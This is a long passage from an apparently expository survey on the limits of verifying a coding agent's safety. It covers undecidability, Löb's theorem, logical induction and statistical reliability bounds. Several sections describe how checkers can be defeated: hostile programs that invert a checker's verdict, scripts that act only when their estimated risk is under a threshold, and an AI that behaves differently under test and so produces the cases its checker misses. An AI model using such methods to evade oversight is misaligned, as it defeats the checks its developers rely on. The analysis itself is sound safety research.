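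Calude and Stay defend their assumption with an argument about when programs can stop. If an N-bit program halts, then "run this program and count the steps" is a short description of its stopping time. Most large numbers have no short description, so most late times cannot be its stopping time. Calude and Stay show that beyond about 2^(2N) steps, the possible stopping times have density zero. This is weak evidence that the program will never stop, because any program stops at most once, so its stopping times are rare whether or not it halts.

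Calude and Stay also describe two practical problems. First, the threshold depends on the choice of machine, and one can build a universal machine that tests the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem in mathematics, with a one-bit program. They recommend an "honest" machine, which neither hides nor inflates the number of steps. Second, the threshold grows exponentially with the length of the program. A program that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture takes 3,484 bits on one natural machine, so the threshold would be more than 2^6,969 steps. They consider such computations hopeless.

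A developer could instead record how long the agent's scripts usually run before they halt, and use the records to choose a distribution. That may well be reasonable, but it is induction, because the support comes from the records and the belief that future scripts will be similar.

### Coin flips and adversaries

In the two results above, the program is random. If the program is fixed and only the checker uses randomness, undecidable questions stay undecidable. Karel de Leeuw, Edward Moore, Claude Shannon and Norman Shapiro proved this in 1956 for machines with access to a random source. The previous section gave the argument for the case where the checker is right with probability at least 2/3 on every program.

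Pérez-Acle proves a similar result for a gatekeeper that flips coins, must never admit an unsafe program, and has to admit each safe program only with some positive probability, however small. Any admission happens after finitely many flips, so a computer can try all finite sequences of flips one after another and admit the program as soon as one leads to admission. This procedure would be a gatekeeper without coins that admits every safe program and no unsafe one, which the previous section showed is impossible.

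The 1956 result applies only to coins whose probability of heads a computer can calculate. A coin would help if the digits of its probability of heads encoded the answers to the halting problem, since enough flips would reveal those digits one by one. Nobody knows how to make or recognise such a coin.

An average over random programs is also of little use if an adversary chooses the program. Suppose a checker is wrong about one program in a million. An attacker needs to find only one of those programs and can then submit it repeatedly. If one submission in a thousand comes from this attacker, the checker is wrong at least once in a thousand submissions. This remains true however many other programs in the random draw the checker gets right. An attacker of the tape procedure does not have to search, because any loop prevents a verdict. An AI system that behaves differently under test can also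 act as the attacker by producing the cases that its checker gets wrong.

### Random programs and hostile programs in simulation

Pérez-Acle measured how much random and hostile programs can differ. He drew 2.2 million random programs, 200,000 at each of eleven lengths from 4 to 24 instructions. The programs ran on a simple simulated machine with a few registers (memory slots that hold whole numbers), and one of its instructions was the forbidden action. The test ran each program for a fixed number of steps, from 4 to 4,096, and permitted it if no violation had occurred.

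About 1.6 per cent of the programs were unsafe. A test of 8 steps missed none of the unsafe programs of length 4 but 30.2 per cent of those of length 24. At length 24, the share missed fell to 2.9 per cent with 16 steps and to 0.2 per cent with 32. Across all lengths, a test of 64 steps missed two unsafe programs, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none. Half of the unsafe programs had their first violation within about six steps, and the latest first violation came at step 123.

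He also ran all 483,641 valid programs of up to four instructions that use two registers and the constants 0 and 1. Every unsafe program violated the safety condition by step 6, so an 8-step test classified every program correctly.

Pérez-Acle needed to determine which programs were unsafe without relying on the test itself. He classified a program only if it halted, returned to an earlier configuration, or met another condition that settled the question, such as containing no forbidden instruction. He excluded the rest from the error counts. This avoids calling a program safe just because time ran out, but a program with a very late violation would probably be among those excluded. The absence of errors at 128 steps therefore applies only to the programs he could classify.

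He also tested the confidentiality rule from the previous section. With 64 steps or more, the test wrongly rejected between 0.03 and 0.37 per cent of compliant programs, depending on program length, and this share did not fall as the tests got longer. At 4,096 steps, it wrongly rejected 5,434 programs. Each published the same endless sequence for both secrets but at different speeds, so at any cut-off one report was longer than the other. These errors make a developer reject useful programs but do not let a leak through.

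To make the hostile programs, Pérez-Acle wrote a generator that takes a checker's code and produces the program from the previous section, which does the opposite of the checker's verdict. He tested eight checkers at time limits that doubled from 8 to 1,024 steps, which gave eight hostile programs per checker. The checker that simulated the submitted program for the whole time limit was right all eight times. The other seven were wrong every time, including one that simulated half the time limit, one that searched the code for the forbidden instruction, one that judged programs by their length, and one that flipped a coin. The hostile programs were only a few hundred characters long.

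The coin-flipping checker presumably failed every time because Pérez-Acle fixed the random seeds, which let the hostile program run the checker and get the same flip. If the checker flipped a fresh coin after receiving the program, the program could not predict the verdict and the checker would be right about half the time, which is still far from a safety guarantee.

He also tested four checkers that never approve an unsafe program. For each one, he built the program from the previous section that searches for a certificate of its own safety. None of the checkers approved its program, and none of the programs took the forbidden action within 100,000 steps.

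Pérez-Acle concludes that the obstacle arises with adversarial programs rather than typical ones. His results support this for his random programs, but he adds that other distributions would give other rates. Unlike random programs, a coding agent's scripts contain deliberate loops and often wait for a date, a file or a reply from a server, so a violation could come much later than step 123 even if nobody intends harm.

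### Two devices that infer each other

Brcic and Yampolskiy cite Wolpert's work on inference devices, rather than any of these results, for their claim that uncertainty weakens the impossibility theorems. *Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) gives the definitions and theorems of that work in full.

An inference device is a pair of functions on the set of all possible histories of the universe. The set-up function gives the device's configuration in each history, and the conclusion function gives its answer, 1 for yes or -1 for no. The definition requires only that each answer occur in some history. It sets no limit on computing power, so the theorems would apply even to a device that could solve the halting problem.

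A device infers a quantity if, for each value the quantity can take, the device has a set-up that guarantees a correct answer to whether the quantity has that value. To infer another device, it therefore needs a set-up that correctly answers "Is the other device answering yes?" and a set-up that correctly answers "Is the other device answering no?". Two devices are distinguishable if every set-up of one can occur together with every set-up of the other. In these terms, the theorem from the first section is that no two distinguishable devices can infer each other. If they could, some history would contain the conflicting set-ups of Bob and Alice.

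Wolpert also gives an exact definition of the accuracy scale from the first section. For each question, he takes the device's best set-up, writes its answer and the true answer as 1 or -1, and averages their product over the distribution of histories. The device's accuracy is the mean of these averages over all the questions. An accuracy of 1/2 means the device is right 75 per cent of the time on average.

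We can see where the first section's limit of 1/4 for independent, equally likely set-ups comes from by drawing a table with a row for each of Bob's two set-ups and a column for each of Alice's. Each cell contains 1 if their answers always agree, -1 if they always differ, and a number in between if they sometimes agree. Bob is perfect only if one row contains only 1s and the other only -1s. Each column then contains one 1 and one -1, which average to 0, so Alice can only guess.

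For any entries in the table, the two accuracies add up to at most 1, which implies the limit on their product. In Wolpert's example with both accuracies at 1/2, each device answers one of its two questions perfectly and the other no better than chance.

Wolpert's exact theorem leaves open that both devices might be right 99 per cent of the time. The probabilistic version rules this out when the set-ups are independent and equally likely, so it is hardly a milder limit. If a developer's monitoring software tries to predict an agent while the agent tries to predict the monitor, this would mean that one can predict well only if the other predicts less well.

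The limit becomes milder when the conflicting set-ups rarely occur together. In the first section's example with sixteen histories, the distribution made the conflicting pair rare. The pair can also be rare for independent devices if each nearly always uses one particular set-up, and both accuracies can then approach 1 under Wolpert's general formula. Hamkins and Miasnikov's theorem works similarly, because the hard programs still exist but the random draw almost never selects them.

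Wolpert's result therefore supports the survey's thesis only if the distribution is favourable, and it gives no reason to expect that in practice. Suppose Bob nearly always uses his set-up for asking whether Alice is answering yes, and Alice nearly always uses hers for asking whether Bob is answering yes. Their answers can agree almost every time, so both are almost always right. If an adversary makes Alice always use her other set-up, their answers differ and Bob is almost always wrong, although Bob has not changed.

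## How degrees of belief weaken the limits on self-reference

A developer with one particular deterministic agent cannot appeal to a random draw of programs, but can still be more or less confident about what the agent's code will do. These degrees of belief avoid some of the limits on proof. A system of probabilities can describe itself to any precision short of exactness, even though a consistent theory cannot prove its own reliability. One algorithm assigns probabilities that eventually become accurate about whether a program will take a forbidden action within a stated time. However, the theory behind the algorithm does not establish how long this takes, so it gives no bound for the developer's agent.

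### Tarski's theorem and Löb's theorem

In a theory that includes ordinary arithmetic, sentences can refer to other sentences by code numbers. We can write 'φ' for the code number of a sentence φ. A truth predicate would be a formula True for which the theory proves

True('φ') ↔ φ

for every sentence φ. Alfred Tarski showed in the 1930s that no consistent theory of this kind has such a formula. If it had one, we could construct a liar sentence G that amounts to "this sentence is not true", so that G ↔ ¬True('G'). The formula also gives True('G') ↔ G, and together these make True('G') equivalent to its own negation.

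Provability is easier to express than truth, because a computer can check proofs and arithmetic can describe what computers do. Logicians write □φ for "the theory T proves φ". We might hope that T could at least prove □φ → φ for every φ, which would mean that it proves its own proofs reliable. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that it cannot do this in any useful way:

if T ⊢ □φ → φ, then T ⊢ φ.

The symbol ⊢ means "proves". In words, T can prove that a proof of φ would be reliable only if it already proves φ.

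The argument uses a sentence S that is equivalent to □S → φ, where □S means "T proves S". If T proved S, it would also prove □S, because proofs in T can be checked in T, and from S and □S it would prove φ. This reasoning can be formalized in T, so T proves □S → □φ. If T also proves □φ → φ, then it proves □S → φ, which is equivalent to S. So T proves S, and therefore φ.

Gödel's theorem that a consistent theory cannot prove its own consistency is a special case. If φ is a false statement such as 0 = 1, then □φ → φ means that T does not prove 0 = 1, or equivalently that T is consistent.

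### Why an agent cannot approve its successor

Suppose the coding agent takes an action only after proving in T that the action is safe. It now considers replacing itself with a faster version that uses the same rule and theory. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this situation in a 2013 draft. According to the announcement, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, they wanted "tiling" agents, whose decision systems approve building very similar agents.

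The agent cannot check each of the successor's future actions in advance, because a faster successor is useful only when it finds actions that the agent would not have found. The agent therefore has to argue in general terms that the successor will take an action b only if it has a proof in T that b is safe, and so b will be safe. The step from having a proof to being safe is □Safe(b) → Safe(b). By Löb's theorem, T proves this for a particular action only if it already proves that the action is safe. The agent can therefore approve only a successor whose every action the agent could have proved safe in advance.

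The agent could instead approve a successor that uses a weaker theory. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* (Yudkowsky, 2013) explains that a theory can prove only weaker theories sound, so mathematical strength would drop with each replacement. If engineers prepared ten theories, each proving the next one sound, the agent could replace itself only nine times.

If T is sound and the model is accurate, the successor is still as safe as the original, and an engineer who trusts T can approve it. The difficulty arises only when the agent itself has to approve the successor.

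### A probability function that describes itself

Under Tarski's theorem, a language cannot contain its own truth predicate. Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found a way around this limit in the 2013 paper *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*. They showed that a language can contain a symbol for a probability function P that assigns probabilities to all the language's sentences, including those about P. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety research group, called the result a "loophole" in its 2013 announcement, *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper*.

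P has to be coherent. It must assign 1 to every theorem and 0 to every contradiction, and if two sentences exclude each other, the probability that one of them holds must be the sum of their probabilities. It also has to satisfy a reflection principle. For every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b,

if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P('φ') < b) = 1.

So if the probability of a sentence really lies strictly between two numbers, P is certain that it does.

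Yudkowsky tests the principle on a probabilistic version of the liar, "You assign this statement a probability less than 30 per cent", or G ↔ P('G') < 0.3. If P(G) were below 0.3, then by the reflection principle P would assign probability 1 to that fact, and hence to G, which is a contradiction. If P(G) were above 0.3, P would assign probability 1 to that fact, and hence probability 0 to G, which is also a contradiction. The only remaining value is exactly 0.3, and it causes no contradiction. P assigns probability 1 to P(G) lying between 0.2999 and 0.3001, or within any narrower range around 0.3. It assigns probability 0.3 to P(G) being slightly below 0.3, and 0.7 to P(G) being at or slightly above 0.3.

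The paradox would return if P had exact knowledge of its own probabilities. If P assigned probability 1 to the statement that P(G) is exactly 0.3, it would also assign probability 1 to G being false, so P(G) would be 0. A comment on Yudkowsky's post compares this to programming, where programmers don't rely on exact comparisons between decimal numbers that the computer has rounded.

The proof that such a P exists uses a fixed-point theorem, which we can illustrate with G. For each possible value of P(G), we ask which probabilities for G are consistent with knowing that value to any desired precision, but not exactly. If the value is below 0.3, the only consistent probability is 1, and if it is above 0.3, the only one is 0. If it is exactly 0.3, any probability from 0 to 1 is consistent, including 0.3 itself, so 0.3 is a fixed point. Christiano and his co-authors prove that a single function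 P can meet this condition for all sentences at once.

### The costs of the construction

No algorithm can calculate P, even to within a tenth. If one could, we could write a program that uses it to calculate the probability of "this program outputs 1", then outputs 0 if the result is above one half and 1 otherwise. Each step of the program can be proved in T, so T proves what the program outputs, and P must assign the sentence a probability of 0 or 1. But the program always does the opposite of what the calculated value indicates, so that value is wrong by at least one half.

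The post *reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* describes a stranger drawback. It considers a sentence H equivalent to P('H') < 1. If P(H) were below 1, the reflection principle would require P to assign H probability 1, which is a contradiction, so P(H) is 1. P then assigns probability 1 to the claim that P('H') is below 1, and also to the claims that it is above 0.9, above 0.99 and above every other ordinary fraction less than 1. No ordinary number meets all these conditions, so P gives probability zero to every interpretation of arithmetic that contains only ordinary numbers. The flaw concerns statements about P itself, and one can still choose a P that is right about every ordinary statement of arithmetic, including which programs halt. The post also shows that the problem disappears if the rule for adding probabilities applies only to finitely many alternatives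 at a time.

Self-consistent beliefs can also support a bad decision. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post describes an agent that can either take $5 or gamble on a sentence G, which has probability 0.1 because G ↔ P('G') < 0.1. The gamble pays $10 if G is false and nothing if it is true, so it should be worth about $9. But there appears to be a coherent P that satisfies the reflection principle, assigns probability 1 to the agent taking the $5, and assigns G a probability above 0.5 conditional on the agent gambling. The agent then values the gamble at less than $5 and takes the $5, which is consistent with P. Another commenter reports similar problems and explains that the reflection principle need not hold conditional on an action to which P assigns probability 0. An agent could likewise reject a safe action because of a baseless belief about its consequences.

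MIRI's announcement quotes the paper's view that "very little is lost" by giving some sentences intermediate probabilities, because people already have to treat most meaningful claims that way. This seems fair for the liar sentences. The lack of an algorithm matters more to a developer, who needs a number for a specific program. Catrin Campbell-Moore's *How to express self-referential probability* develops an alternative that gives some self-referential sentences a range of probabilities instead of a single value.

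### A market in mathematical sentences

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives an algorithm that computes probabilities as prices in an imaginary market. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents represents a probability of 75 per cent. The market opens once a day, and between openings a slow theorem-prover adds to a public list of proven sentences.

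Traders buy and sell at the posted prices. A trader's computing time on day n may grow no faster than some fixed power of n. This limit is fairly arbitrary, and *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the same theory, notes that the definition does not depend on it. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay within a fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit. These gains and losses are the values its holdings could have, given what the theorem-prover has established so far. A logical inductor is a computable series of prices that no such trader exploits.

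Suppose the market always priced "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents. A trader could buy one share a day. If the proof appeared on day 10, the trader would have risked at most $5 by then, and would earn a guaranteed 50 cents on every share bought after that. The trader's gains would grow without limit, so a logical inductor cannot keep this price.

To construct a logical inductor, Garrabrant and colleagues require each trader's orders to change continuously with prices. A trader that buys at a low price and sells at a high one must therefore do neither at some price in between. The algorithm combines more and more traders into a single large one and, each day, looks for prices at which that trader has no reason to trade.

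Any pattern that an efficient trader could profit from must eventually show up in the prices. Suppose a fast procedure generates a sequence of provable sentences whose proofs get longer and longer. If the price of the newest sentence fell below 99 cents infinitely often, a trader could buy a share each time, wait for the proof, make at least one cent and start again. Since no trader can exploit the market, this happens only finitely many times. The same argument works for any threshold below $1, so the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches $1, even if its proof will not appear for centuries. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the market to G. H. Hardy, who could come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproven formulas after checking enough of the earlier ones.

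### Consistency, halting and forbidden actions

The first of two consequences for safety concerns the theory's own consistency. Let f be any computable function, however fast it grows. If T is consistent, the price of "T has no proof of at most f(n) symbols that ends in a contradiction" approaches $1 as n increases. Each of these sentences is provable, because one could check every proof up to that length. Each is also quick to write down, because it contains the definition of f rather than the digits of f(n).

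The price of the unlimited claim "T is consistent" also converges, but to a value below $1. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a sentence's price approaches $1 only if T proves it, and by Gödel's theorem T does not prove its own consistency. The prices can therefore reflect growing confidence that T is consistent over any computable length of proof, but never certainty about all lengths.

The second consequence concerns programs that never halt. Suppose a fast procedure generates such programs, one for each day. The degree of belief in "program n halts within f(n) steps" then approaches zero. As before, this is because running program n for f(n) steps would prove that it doesn't halt in that time.

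We can replace halting with a forbidden action. Suppose a fast procedure generates scripts that never delete a file outside the project folder. The probability assigned to "script n deletes such a file within 2ⁿ steps" approaches zero as n grows. On day 100, the step limit is more than 10³⁰, far more than anyone could run.

The result also applies to a single program considered day after day, such as the earlier one that takes the forbidden action if it finds a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture. The price of "this program takes the forbidden action within 2ⁿ steps" approaches $0 if the conjecture is true and $1 if it is false.

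For a single program, however, this is a modest achievement, because a developer could also be right from some day onwards by assigning a violation probability zero until it occurs and probability one afterwards. The market does better with a stream of new programs. Suppose each new script violates the specification, but only after a longer delay than the last. The developer's rule would initially assign each violation probability zero. If a fast procedure generates the scripts, the market eventually prices new ones as unsafe long before their violations occur. If only some of the scripts are unsafe and no efficient method can predict which, the price approaches the long-run frequency of unsafe scripts, which would be one cent if one script in a hundred were unsafe.

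This supports Brcic and Yampolskiy's thesis better than the Wolpert result they cite. The theorems weaken the limits on deduction for any sequence of programs that a fast procedure can generate, and they require no favourable distribution over programs. Real tasks may not form such a sequence, since they come from customers and no known procedure generates customers' requests.

The claim that a program will never take the forbidden action is harder. If the program is safe but T cannot prove it, the price of "never" settles below $1, as with consistency. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that this is partly unavoidable, because no computable method can both have consistent beliefs in the limit and become certain of every true universal claim as it sees more of its instances.

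### A hostile script in the market

The market also changes the outcome for hostile programs like those in Pérez-Acle's simulations, which do the opposite of a checker's verdict. Suppose a script calculates the market's price for "this script takes the forbidden action" and takes the action only if the price is below 50 cents. If the prices for such scripts stayed well below 50 cents, traders could profit by buying, and if they stayed well above, by selling. The prices therefore approach 50 cents. A price near 50 cents is less misleading than a confident wrong verdict, but it doesn't help the developer decide whether to run the script.

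The outcome is worse if the developer runs every script whose price is below a fixed limit, such as one millionth of a dollar. An attacker can write scripts that take the forbidden action exactly when their price is below that limit. Their prices approach one millionth of a dollar, which looks reassuring, but every one of these scripts that the developer runs takes the forbidden action. An accurate average over all the scripts submitted does not protect a developer who runs only some of them, if the attacker knows how the developer chooses.

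### How long the developer would have to wait

All these theorems describe what happens as the number of days goes to infinity. If the coding agent writes a million scripts, one a day, the market could be badly wrong about all of them and still satisfy the theorems.

Garrabrant and colleagues show that a logical inductor remains one even if its prices are changed on any finite number of days. For example, setting all its prices on day 23 to zero would not disqualify it, because no trader can make unlimited gains from a single bad day. So the criterion alone implies nothing about the prices on any day that the developer could name in advance.

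A particular algorithm could in principle do better than the criterion requires, but only up to a limit. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if T cannot prove a sentence, its price settles at or below 1 − C·2⁻ᵏ dollars, where C is a fixed positive number and k is the length of the shortest program that outputs the sentence. Suppose we could calculate, for any sentence and any distance, a day after which the price stays within that distance of its final value. The sentence's own length gives an upper limit on k, so we could calculate a minimum gap between $1, the final price of a provable sentence, and the highest final price the sentence could have if it were unprovable. We could then wait until the price was close enough to its final value to tell whether T proves the sentence. No algorithm can do that for all sentences of arithmetic, for much the same reason that none can decide halting.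 The deductive limit therefore remains in a different form, because the price of every provable sentence can eventually be right, but no algorithm can calculate in general how long this takes.

A usable rate might still exist for special classes of programs, but Garrabrant and colleagues do not offer one. They say their algorithm has "poor convergence bounds" and uses its resources inefficiently, and they call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". For safety, it is mainly useful as a standard for good reasoning about fixed computations. Researchers who study heuristic arguments about neural networks pursue a more practical version of the same aim, which a later section describes.

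### Trust between agents without proof

Probability also helps with the successor problem. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) say that one agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other when given the chance. They credit Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for agents who reason with probabilities.

We can see why by reading □φ in the proof of Löb's theorem as a claim about probability. If □φ means "φ has probability at least 0.99", the bound can weaken with each inference. When A and "if A, then B" each have probability 0.99, we can infer only that B has probability at least 0.98. If □φ means "φ has probability exactly 1", the inferences preserve that probability, but the proof also needs the agent to know that it is exactly 1. The reflection principle makes the agent certain only that it is above 0.99, above 0.999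 and so on.

Even with no obstacle to trusting its later self, an agent still needs a reason to do so. Garrabrant and colleagues partly supply one by proving that the probabilities a logical inductor assigns now come to reflect trust in those it will assign later. Demski and colleagues look for a reason that applies to decisions. They prove that, under certain assumptions, an agent that chooses each action by its expected value under its initial beliefs never strictly prefers to modify itself. The agent does not have to foresee its later actions, as long as it knows the rule it will use to choose them.

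The results rest on strong assumptions. Each modification may change only one later response, and a forced response must be worth exactly as much as the same response chosen freely. The agent must also value its own future best choice at no less than the true maximum, before it knows what that choice will be. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. They present their results as mathematical sketches.

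The theorem concerns whether an agent keeps its way of making decisions, and it holds whatever the agent values. A coding agent that places no value on customers' files would be just as willing to leave that indifference unchanged. A developer would therefore need separate evidence that the first agent is safe before treating its trust in later versions as evidence that those versions are safe.

Demski and colleagues would like to replace the idealised beliefs in their theorem with those of a logical inductor, but a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything. This is a serious problem for an agent that judges every later action from its initial beliefs, because arbitrary initial beliefs could distort its decisions long after it has learned better. The researchers suggest further conditions on the early beliefs and conjecture that some version of these would give a more realistic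 theorem, though they expect it would still be "woefully unrealistic".

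## What a record of clean tests shows about the failure rate

After 10,000 clean tests, the developer of the coding agent still cannot rule out a failure rate of 3 in 10,000, which would mean about 300 violations in the next million tasks. This bound is weak, but unlike the theorems about logical inductors, it applies to a particular agent and a finite amount of evidence. A stronger claim requires either far more tests or a belief about the agent that does not come from the tests.

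### The rule of three

Suppose the agent's failure rate is p. It then completes one randomly drawn task without a violation with probability 1 − p, and n independent tasks with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher p is, the less probable a clean record becomes. To find a bound at the 95 per cent confidence level, the developer looks for the value of p at which a clean record would have a probability of only 5 per cent:

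(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. With 10,000 clean tests, the bound is 3 in 10,000. If the true rate were any higher, fewer than one test series in twenty would come out clean.

The 300 violations are an upper bound at this confidence level, and the true number could well be zero. To bring the expected number in a million tasks below one, the developer needs a bound of one in a million, which requires about three million clean tests. Even at a failure rate of one in a million, at least one violation in the million tasks is more likely than not. For at least a 95 per cent chance of no violation, the failure rate must be below about 5 in 100 million, and showing this at the same confidence level takes about 58 million clean tests.

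A single violation raises the upper bound on the failure rate. If 10,000 tests produce one violation, the bound is the failure rate at which there would be a 5 per cent chance of seeing at most one, which is about 4.7 in 10,000.

The confidence level is also valid only if the developer does not test several versions of the agent and report only the best result. Suppose a developer tests twenty versions, each with a true failure rate of 4 in 10,000. Each has about a 1.8 per cent chance of passing 10,000 tests, so the chance that at least one passes is about 31 per cent. The developer would then announce a false bound of 3 in 10,000 for that version.

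### What a prior adds

Customers may prefer to know the chance that the next million tasks will all go well, but they can't calculate it from a confidence level without a prior.

A common choice for someone who knows nothing about the agent is the uniform prior, which treats all failure rates between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The average of (1 − p)ⁿ over all these rates is 1/(n + 1), so this is the prior probability of n clean tasks. The probability of n + m clean tasks is likewise 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives the probability of m more clean tasks after n clean tests:

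(n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

For 10,000 tests and a million further tasks, this is 10,001/1,010,001, or about 1 per cent.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, derive almost the same rule for software that runs continuously. If a program has run for t₀ hours without failing, an observer who started from complete ignorance should assign probability t₀/(t₀ + t) to its running for another t hours without failing. The chance that the program will double its clean record is therefore one half, however long the record is.

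The uniform prior gives no weight to the possibility that the agent never fails, since it spreads belief over a continuous range and any single value receives probability zero. A reviewer may have reasons to take this possibility seriously. For example, the agent might delete files only through the gateway program with the three-step proof. Suppose the reviewer assigns a probability of 90 per cent to "never fails" and spreads the remaining 10 per cent evenly over all failure rates. The chance that the next million tasks are clean is then

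(0.9 + 0.1/1,010,001) / (0.9 + 0.1/10,001),

or about 99.999 per cent.

The same 10,000 tests support 1 per cent or 99.999 per cent, depending on the prior. The second figure is so high mainly because of how the reviewer spread the remaining 10 per cent. The reviewer assigned nearly all of it to failure rates that 10,000 tests would have exposed, and only one part in 10,000 to rates below 1 in 10,000, so the clean record ruled out almost every faulty agent that the reviewer had considered possible.

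Developers find and fix frequent failures first, so the faults that remain before the final tests tend to cause failures only rarely. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in every 5,000 years of execution.

### The most pessimistic prior

Peter Bishop, Bev Littlewood, Lorenzo Strigini, Xingyu Zhao and colleagues developed conservative Bayesian inference to avoid this kind of accidental optimism. The assessor states only the beliefs they can defend, and the method uses the prior that gives the worst answer among all those consistent with these beliefs. As *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) explains, any more pessimistic prior would contradict something the assessor has stated. The beliefs can be modest. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme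 Environments* (2018) gives the example of an assessor who is 90 per cent confident that the probability of a catastrophic failure from a certain unsafe state is below 0.001.

Suppose the coding agent's reviewer stands by the 90 per cent for "never fails" but has no view about the failure rate if the agent is faulty. The most unfavourable assumption is not a high failure rate, because the tests would probably have revealed it. It is not an extremely low one either, because such an agent would probably get through the next million tasks. The worst case lies in between, at about 4.7 violations in a million tasks. An agent with this rate passes 10,000 tests with a probability of about 95.4 per cent, but it completes a further million tasks without a violation less than 1 per cent of the time. If the whole remaining 10 per cent sits at this rate, the chance of a clean million is

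(0.9 + 0.1 × 0.954 × 0.009) / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.954),

or about 90.5 per cent. The tests have raised the reviewer's belief in "never fails" from 90 per cent to only 90.4 per cent.

The table also gives the results for a million clean tests, and for a reviewer who is 90 per cent sure that the agent's failure rate is very low, rather than that it is zero.

| Prior belief | Chance of no violation in the next million tasks, after 10,000 clean tests | The same, after 1,000,000 clean tests |
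|---|---|---|
| All failure rates equally likely | 1% | 50% |
| 90% "never fails", the rest spread evenly | 99.999% | 99.99999% |
| 90% "never fails", the rest as unfavourable as possible | 90.5% | 97.4% |
| 90% "at most one in a million", everything else as unfavourable as possible | 33% | 36% |

The last row shows how much the reviewer gains from believing that the agent never fails. A failure rate of exactly one in a million is consistent with the weaker belief, and an agent with that rate will probably violate the specification at least once in a million tasks. Another 990,000 clean tests hardly change this. A proof that covers part of the system can therefore be valuable even to a developer who thinks in probabilities, because few other things can justify believing that the agent never fails.

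A good track record could also justify the reviewer's 90 per cent. Littlewood and Strigini imagine a development method that has succeeded in all n of its previous uses. An observer who began with no opinion about the method should expect it to succeed next time with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 90 per cent after eight successes. However, the developer would have to know that the eight earlier agents never fail, which is as hard to establish as the claim about the new one. The new agent would also have to resemble the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a convincing measure of similarity between software products.

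The worst-case prior depends on the question as well as on the stated beliefs. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), which applies the method to self-driving cars, warns that an assessor who reuses the worst-case prior from one question to answer another will be too optimistic. Suppose the coding agent's reviewer now asks about the next 10,000 tasks instead of the next million, but keeps the assumed failure rate of 4.7 in a million. The calculation gives a 99.6 per cent chance of no violation. The true worst case for this question is a failure rate about fifteen times higher, which gives a 97.4 per cent chance.

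An assessor who can defend more detailed prior beliefs gets a less pessimistic answer. According to *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025), the worst-case result approaches the ordinary Bayesian one as the assessor specifies more of the prior. For the coding agent, a prior spread evenly over failure rates can raise the reviewer's figure from 90.5 to 99.999 per cent, but only if the reviewer has evidence for that prior.

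### One failure in a billion hours

Engineers met these limits long before anyone wanted to certify AI agents. Littlewood and Strigini quote a requirement for civil transport aircraft of fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours of operation. This is less extreme than it sounds, because in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years of service, a critical system that just meets the requirement would still have about a one-in-ten chance of causing at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

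Under their rule, an observer without prior beliefs needs a billion failure-free hours of testing, about 114,000 years, to conclude that the system has an even chance of running another billion hours without failure. An assessor who needs a median time to failure of a million hours but can test for only a thousand must in effect believe that the system meets this requirement before the test begins.

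Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion at NASA the same year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, or about one failure every ten billion hours on average. Testing a single unit would take more than a million years on average to produce one failure. Testing 10,000 units at once would still take 114 years, and one observed failure gives only a very rough estimate of the rate.

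They then asked whether developers could save time by fixing each fault as it appears and extrapolating the improvement. In one program from an earlier experiment, the probability of failure per input fell from 98 per cent after the first fix to less than 0.1 per cent after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to meet the flight requirement. At ten inputs a second, the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

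Littlewood and Strigini saw the same diminishing returns in test data from a command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The most frequent faults show up first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the program less. A fix can also introduce a new fault. In their view, only a long run of the repaired program without a failure can give confidence that it has not.

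The coding agent is easier to test than a flight computer in some respects. Butler and Finelli note that testing becomes feasible for a system that receives inputs rarely in use but can process them quickly in a test. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, about 16 days of testing would be enough for their requirement. A developer can also copy an agent cheaply, whereas the fault-tolerant computers Butler and Finelli had in mind were so expensive that testers rarely had more than ten. If each task takes ten minutes, 10,000 copies can complete three million tests in about two days and three billion in under six years.

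The developer's difficulty is getting three million realistic tasks and a correct verdict on each. Butler and Finelli observe that judging an output often takes much longer than producing it. For an agent that changes hundreds of files in one session, judging is likely to remain the most time-consuming part.

### How far driving has taken the evidence

Self-driving cars test this reasoning on a scale that no AI agent has yet matched in public records. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far such cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. American drivers were then causing 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve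 and a half years to cover that distance.

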